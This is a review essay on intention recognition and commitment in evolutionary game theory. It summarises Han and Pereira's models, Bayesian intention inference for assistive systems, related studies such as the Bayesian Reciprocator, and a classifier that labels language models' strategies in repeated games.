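*Intention Recognition, Commitment and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012) describes a player that combines the two methods. Before the game, this player predicts whether its partner will cooperate and gives the prediction a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is above a threshold θ, the player cooperates with an expected cooperator and defects against an expected defector. Otherwise it pays an arrangement cost and proposes a commitment. If the partner accepts, the player cooperates, and a partner who then defects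 must pay compensation. If the partner refuses, they do not play. A player with θ = 1 always proposes a commitment, and one with θ = 0 always acts on its prediction.

With b = 2 and c = 1, Han and colleagues first set the arrangement cost at 0.05 and the compensation at 4. A fake committer, who accepts and then defects, gets −2, while the proposer gets 2.95. Even with such a strong agreement, players who sometimes trusted their predictions did better over a wide range of θ than players who always asked for a commitment. This advantage grew when Han and colleagues raised the arrangement cost or lowered the compensation.

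The 2015 paper adds pure proposers, who always ask for a commitment, and free-riders, who cooperate if someone else arranges an agreement and otherwise defect. In the main example b = 4, c = 1, the arrangement cost is 2 and the compensation is 4. When a pure proposer meets a free-rider, the proposer earns 1 and the free-rider earns 3. Two pure proposers share the arrangement cost and earn 2 each, so free-riders can displace them. The combined player has a defence against free-riders. It can predict that they will defect without an agreement, so it can defect too and avoid the arrangement cost.

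### Why an intermediate threshold does best

In the 2015 model, every level of confidence is equally likely and, in the main example, the probability that a prediction is correct equals the confidence. Averaged over all its predictions, the player is right only half the time. The formulas that Han and colleagues give for this model lead to these average payoffs in the main example:

| Threshold θ | Two combined players, each | Defector against a combined player | Free-rider against a combined player |
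|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.04 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

When the threshold θ is 0, the player trusts too many bad predictions, and defectors earn more against it than it earns against another player using the same strategy. When θ is 1, it gives up some of its payoff to arrange agreements, while free-riders benefit from them without giving up anything. Two players using the combined strategy earn more from each other than a free-rider earns from either only when θ is between about 0.23 and 0.63.

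Han and colleagues' results fit this. Over a large range of thresholds, the population consisted of combined players most of the time, though they did less well when θ was very low or very high. At θ = 0.28, free-riders tended to replace pure proposers, and combined players tended to replace free-riders. The best threshold was lower when predictions were more accurate or agreements cost more, and it depended little on the amount of compensation. Adding the combined player increased cooperation most when agreements were expensive or compensation was low, the conditions in which pure proposers do badly.

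Two assumptions help the combined player. When it meets a pure proposer, the proposer is assumed to make the offer first and pay the whole arrangement cost, because the combined player is still thinking. In the main example this gives the combined player 3 and the proposer 1. The combined player also pays nothing for its predictions, although recognisers paid for theirs in the Artificial Life paper. At any threshold, combined players earn at most 0.14 more per game from one another than a free-rider earns from them, so a charge larger than that would let the free-rider earn more.

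Recognition does not make agreements work when they cost too much to arrange. When the arrangement cost rose to 3, equal to the whole reward b − c, free-riders dominated the population 48% of the time, combined players 17% and pure proposers 2%.

Better predictions can make agreements unnecessary. In a supplement to the 2015 paper, Han and colleagues varied prediction accuracy, with b = 2 and c = 1. When agreements cost 0.25 and compensation was 4, players could do well on recognition alone if their accuracy was at least 0.9. When agreements cost 1 and compensation was 2, an accuracy of at least 0.6 was enough.

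The model assumes this accuracy and does not explain how a player could reach it in a single round. Han and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, in which people who had met only briefly picked out intending defectors at more than twice the rate expected by chance.

A later model suggests that free-riders can also be useful. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* allows several strategies to coexist, whereas the 2015 calculations allow at most two at a time. In the one-round game, proposers who did not know whether others intended to accept an agreement needed free-riders to help isolate defectors. When proposers knew those intentions beforehand, they could spread without free-riders.

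## Inferring the intentions of people and AI agents

In the population models, a recogniser chooses between two or four possible intentions. A machine that helps people must consider many more and can observe only some of the reasons behind them. In their 2013 review, Han and Pereira compare methods for this harder task and argue for one of their own.

### Two families of methods

The oldest programs check for consistency, keeping every intention for which some known plan matches the actions so far. If someone fills a kettle, making tea and making coffee both remain possible, and such a program cannot choose between them. Probabilistic methods rank the remaining intentions by how likely they are, so they can choose. Most use Bayesian networks or Markov models, which describe behaviour as a chain of steps with a probability for each.

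Han and Pereira prefer Bayesian networks but find several gaps in earlier work. Many systems gave each intention a fixed prior probability, even though a person is more likely to want a drink on a hot day, for example. They also treated intentions as independent, even when pursuing one might rule out another. Most ignored context, though a 1995 traffic-monitoring system by David Pynadath and Michael Wellman was an exception. Han and Pereira knew of only one earlier system that could tell when someone had abandoned an intention, and its designers had tested it on just three intentions.

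They see the last two gaps as connected because, in Bratman's view, people change their intentions for reasons. An observer who knows those reasons can expect a change of mind that someone watching only their actions may notice late. This is the reason for combining logic programming with Bayesian networks. The logic program uses facts and rules to work out which intentions make sense in the situation, and the network weighs the uncertain evidence for each.

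Han and Pereira measure rival methods against features of their own, so their review is not neutral. Their claim that nobody had yet built a decision-making system with real intention recognition inside it also looks too broad. Their reference list includes the Lumière project of 1998, in which Eric Horvitz and colleagues inferred the goals of software users to offer them help.

### An elderly person looking for something

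Pereira and Han's network has three layers, in which reasons lead to intentions and intentions lead to actions. Their main example is an assistant system that sees an elderly woman looking for something in her living room. The system stores small network fragments, some linking an intention to an action and others an intention to its reasons. It selects the fragments that fit the situation and joins them.

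Han's thesis gives numbers for a version with four possible intentions: finding a book, a drink, the television remote control or the light switch. The system combines them with a rule known as Noisy-OR. If intention i alone would make her look around with probability qᵢ, then

P(looking) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…,

where the product includes only the intentions she has. Han sets q at 0.9 for the book, 0.7 for the drink, 0.8 for the remote control and 0.2 for the switch. Someone who wanted both a book and a drink would look around with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97. A full table for four intentions would need 16 probabilities, but Noisy-OR needs only four numbers. In return, the designer has to assume that each intention produces the action independently.

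The system then works backwards from what it sees to the probability of each intention:

| Situation | Book | Drink | Remote control | Light switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light on, television off | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Light on, television on | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The probabilities in a row can add up to more than 1 because she may want several things at once. If the light is on, the television is off and she opens the fridge, the system drops the light switch as too unlikely and adds food as a new possibility. Food becomes the most likely intention at 0.63, ahead of the book at 0.57 and the drink at 0.55.

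In the review's next example, Han and Pereira suppose the system has concluded that the woman wants a drink. A short logic program then chooses between tea and coffee. One rule forbids coffee if she has high blood pressure, and another gives coffee preference if she is sleepy. The preference applies only when both drinks are still allowed, so a sleepy woman with high blood pressure gets tea. A designer can trace the suggestion to a particular rule, which is useful in a care setting. But this simple program treats the intention as either present or absent, so it would respond the same way whether the intention's probability was 0.55 or 0.95.

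Han and Pereira acknowledge that they had no suitable data for testing the method on people who pursue several intentions at once, and that they did not know how well it would scale. To combine competing intentions, they have to assume that the intentions are mutually exclusive. The network also does not represent time explicitly, so the system must keep updating it as the situation changes. They planned to use the system in real homes but had not yet done so.

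### Tests on Linux commands and simulated games

Han tested the method on a plan corpus of Linux commands that other researchers had collected from 56 people at the University of Rochester. The corpus contains 547 sessions, 19 goals and 43 commands. A typical goal was to find a file with a given name. Han trained the system on all the sessions but one, had it predict the goal of the remaining session, and repeated this for every session.

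The system made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.95, its precision, the share of its predictions that were correct, was 78.6%. Its recall, which also counts the occasions when it made no prediction, was only 30.8%. The two figures imply that it made no prediction about three times in five. When Han allowed it four guesses and lowered the threshold to 0.42, precision rose to 88.3% and recall to 61.2%.

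These were good results in 2012, and for a single guess Han reports 14% better precision than the best earlier system. But like earlier researchers, he chose the thresholds that scored best on the same sessions, which inflates the figures a little.

A bigger problem is that the Linux data contain no context and no changes of mind. When the network contains no reasons for a goal, the method scores goals with the same multiplication that the strategy-based recogniser uses for its partners. The Linux results therefore support a simple classifier but provide little evidence about the value of context.

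Han tested the effect of context separately, in simulated games with seven strategies and 5% noise. Each player used one strategy for ten rounds, might then imitate another player, and played ten more. The recogniser's precision rose by about 5% when it was given information that a player had compared itself with another and how their payoffs differed, and by about 15% when it was also given the other player's strategy.

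The context in this test was unusually informative. Every payoff was a multiple of 5, so two players' totals were either equal or at least 5 points apart. Under Han's imitation rule, a player who is 5 points behind switches with probability 0.993, and one who is 5 points ahead switches with probability 0.007. Given the gap, a recogniser could nearly always determine whether the player had switched. A home assistant would rarely have such clear evidence that someone had changed her mind.

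### How machines infer goals now

*Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes three current approaches. Bayesian models still infer the mental states that could explain an agent's actions. Other systems explicitly represent an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. One of them, a neural network called ToMnet, learns to do this from a few observations. The newest approach uses a large language model to infer what another agent is likely to want. A language model can draw on its general knowledge of human behaviour, whereas Han and Pereira's system needs fragments written by experts or learned from a corpus.

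Researchers often study the ability to infer intentions as theory of mind, the attribution of beliefs, desires and intentions to others. A common test is whether a model can predict what someone with a false belief will do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have also designed new tests to assess theory of mind more robustly.

Success in such tests may not carry over to repeated games. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which larger models reasoned better about other players, but models had limited ability to infer an opponent's strategy from its past moves. Those experiments used models that are at least a year old.

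### Agents with something to hide

Han and Pereira's boldest claim about AI is that in mixed systems, intention recognition "may be the only way agents understand each other". Han credits the point to a 2003 thesis by Clinton Heinze.

The claim that inference may be the only way to learn an agent's intentions is too strong, because an agent can also ask another for a commitment, as in Han and Pereira's own models. Agents built on language models can also talk to one another in ordinary language. Inference matters most when an agent has a reason to lie and no agreement binds it. The population models leave out much of what makes that case difficult.

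The population models leave out deception. In his thesis, Han distinguishes agents who want to be understood from those who are indifferent, those who are hostile to observation and those who act to mislead. His example of a misleading agent is Aesop's fox, who praises the crow's singing so that she will drop her cheese. The standard strategies in the population models are all indifferent, since none of them changes its behaviour because a recogniser is watching. Even so, the record-based recogniser loses to a partner who simply alternates, and an agent that set out to deceive it could do at least as well.

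Recognisers also have difficulty with unfamiliar strategies. Two strategy-based recognisers cooperate only because they happen to mistake each other for WSLS players. A designer of AI agents could not count on a similar coincidence when the agents meet another developer's software.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews the work of Han's group. Han also acknowledges that players in the models can change strategy only at the end of a generation, while real agents can change their intentions during a game. He expects the Bayesian methods to handle this. He concludes that the ability to recognise intentions can improve cooperation between agents and reduce misunderstandings caused by noise, and he hopes that such research will help to organise swarms of robots.

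The same review describes a later model whose players cooperate while their partner does, but check the partner's moves only occasionally after enough rounds of mutual cooperation. When checking takes a lot of effort, they do better than players such as TFT, who check every time. Han expects checking to take more effort when people deal with AI agents, because those agents are less transparent and less able to explain their actions. His argument gives people more reason to rely on trust when an agent's intentions are harder to see.

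### When both players read each other

Two players may each try to recognise the other's intention. *Functional Dynamics by Intention Recognition in Iterated Games* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2018) represents a player's intention as a function that gives the player's response to each action by the other. A player who can recognise the other's intention takes that response into account when choosing an action, while one who cannot treats the other's action as fixed.

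In one of their games, two players spend x₁ and x₂ to compete for a resource worth 1. The stronger player gets r times as much for each unit it spends, so its payoff is

rx₁/(rx₁ + x₂) − x₁.

The weaker player gets the rest of the resource, minus what it spends. With r = 1.5, their formulas give these payoffs:

| Who reads the other | Stronger player | Weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.16 |
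| Only the stronger | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Only the weaker | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Both, perfectly | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The stronger player uses its knowledge to spend more and drive the weaker one back. The weaker player instead spends less, which leads its rival to spend less too, and both gain. If both read each other perfectly, they end up where they started.

Fujimoto and Kaneko prove that a player never loses by reading another player who cannot read it back, but the effect on the other player depends on the game. For example, when two companies compete to supply a market, the company that reads its rival always gains at the rival's expense. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, reading changes nothing, because a partner who takes the other's action as fixed always defects. Intention recognition helps in Han and Pereira's repeated games because some partners reward cooperation in later rounds.

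A second study, *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2021), modeled two players learning from repeated play. One could respond to both players' last moves and the other only to its partner's. Against an opponent who never changed, the better-informed player eventually earned more. When both players learned, the less informed one sometimes exploited the better-informed one, but the reverse never happened in tests from 10,000 random starting points. The better-informed player had become more forgiving after its own defections because it took its own moves into account.

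This exploitation occurs only when T + S is greater than R + P. In the donation game, which Han and Pereira used most, both sums equal b − c, so the problem does not arise. Their record-based recogniser also considers its own moves, so it could be exploited in other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it follows a fixed rule and does not learn to be generous. Both of Fujimoto and Kaneko's papers cite Han and Pereira's work, but neither tests their recognisers.

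### A recogniser that can recognise its own kind

In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed the Bayesian Reciprocator, a player that cares about others to the extent that it believes they are like itself. Its utility is its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by B, the probability it assigns to that player also being a Reciprocator. If giving lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, it gives whenever 3B is greater than 1. It starts with B at one half, so it begins by giving.

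To update B, the Reciprocator has to consider what its partner believes. A partner who refuses to give may be selfish, or may be retaliating because it thinks the Reciprocator is selfish. This could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the chain by assuming that two players who have seen the same events draw the same conclusions, so each needs to track only one shared set of beliefs.

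They first tested the Reciprocator in populations of ten, against selfish players and players who value everyone's payoff equally. The payoffs and available actions changed with every interaction, which ruled out strategies such as TFT. With errors in 2.5% of actions, Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, they did better than selfish players at error rates up to almost 30%.

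Reciprocators also spread when players met only once but could watch one another's dealings with others. Mistakes in observation did more harm here than mistakes in action, because they led players to form different beliefs while assuming that they agreed. Selfish players took over once about 7.5% of observations were wrong.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator's opponents included AllC, AllD, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and WSLS. The Reciprocator was the most common strategy in nearly all the conditions that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried. Cooperation among the older strategies broke down once errors exceeded 10%, while the Reciprocator still came first at two to three times that rate.

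These results support Han and Pereira's general idea, but they come from a different model, and Han and Pereira's own recognisers were not among the opponents. The Reciprocator makes an important improvement on the strategy-based recogniser by including its own type among those it considers. Like that recogniser, though, it has an advantage over a real agent because it starts with a list of the other types in the contest. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake being a Reciprocator without behaving like one. That is reassuring in a long relationship, but a patient cheat could behave well until the stakes were high enough to make a single defection worthwhile.

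### Reading the strategies of language models

Han has since applied strategy recognition to language models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, with Han as a senior author, trained classifiers on simulated games played by AllC, AllD, TFT and WSLS players. The best classifier, a neural network that processes moves in sequence, identified about 94% of strategies correctly at 5% noise. The team then used it to label the behaviour of language models in ten-round games, keeping only cases where its confidence exceeded 0.9.

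WSLS was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B, at 46.5%, and for GPT-4o, at 34.1%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was AllC, at 31.7%, with WSLS close behind. Mistral Large showed no strong preference. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

Some labels are ambiguous because more than one strategy can fit the same game. If two players cooperate in all ten rounds, for example, their moves fit AllC, TFT and WSLS equally well. Huynh and colleagues gave each game every label that fitted, so the percentages describe a mixture of possible strategies. They caution that a language model's behaviour "does not reflect genuine intentions or internal goals". They use "behavioural intention" to mean a rule that connects past moves to the next one, much as Han and Pereira did in 2011.

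Their experiments also show that such a rule can be unstable. The researchers told some models to be cooperative and others to be selfish, and ran the games in English and Vietnamese. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, GPT-4o never cooperated when told to be selfish. When told to be cooperative, it cooperated much more in English than in Vietnamese. An agent that had learned to predict GPT-4o in one language could misjudge it in the other.

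The models in this study did not see the classifier's conclusions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a related study, cites the Artificial Life paper and Han's 2013 book on intention recognition and commitment. To test Han and Pereira's idea directly, researchers could give only some language-model agents a recogniser's predictions about their partners. They could then see which agents earned more, and whether the whole group cooperated more or the informed agents merely became better at exploiting the rest.
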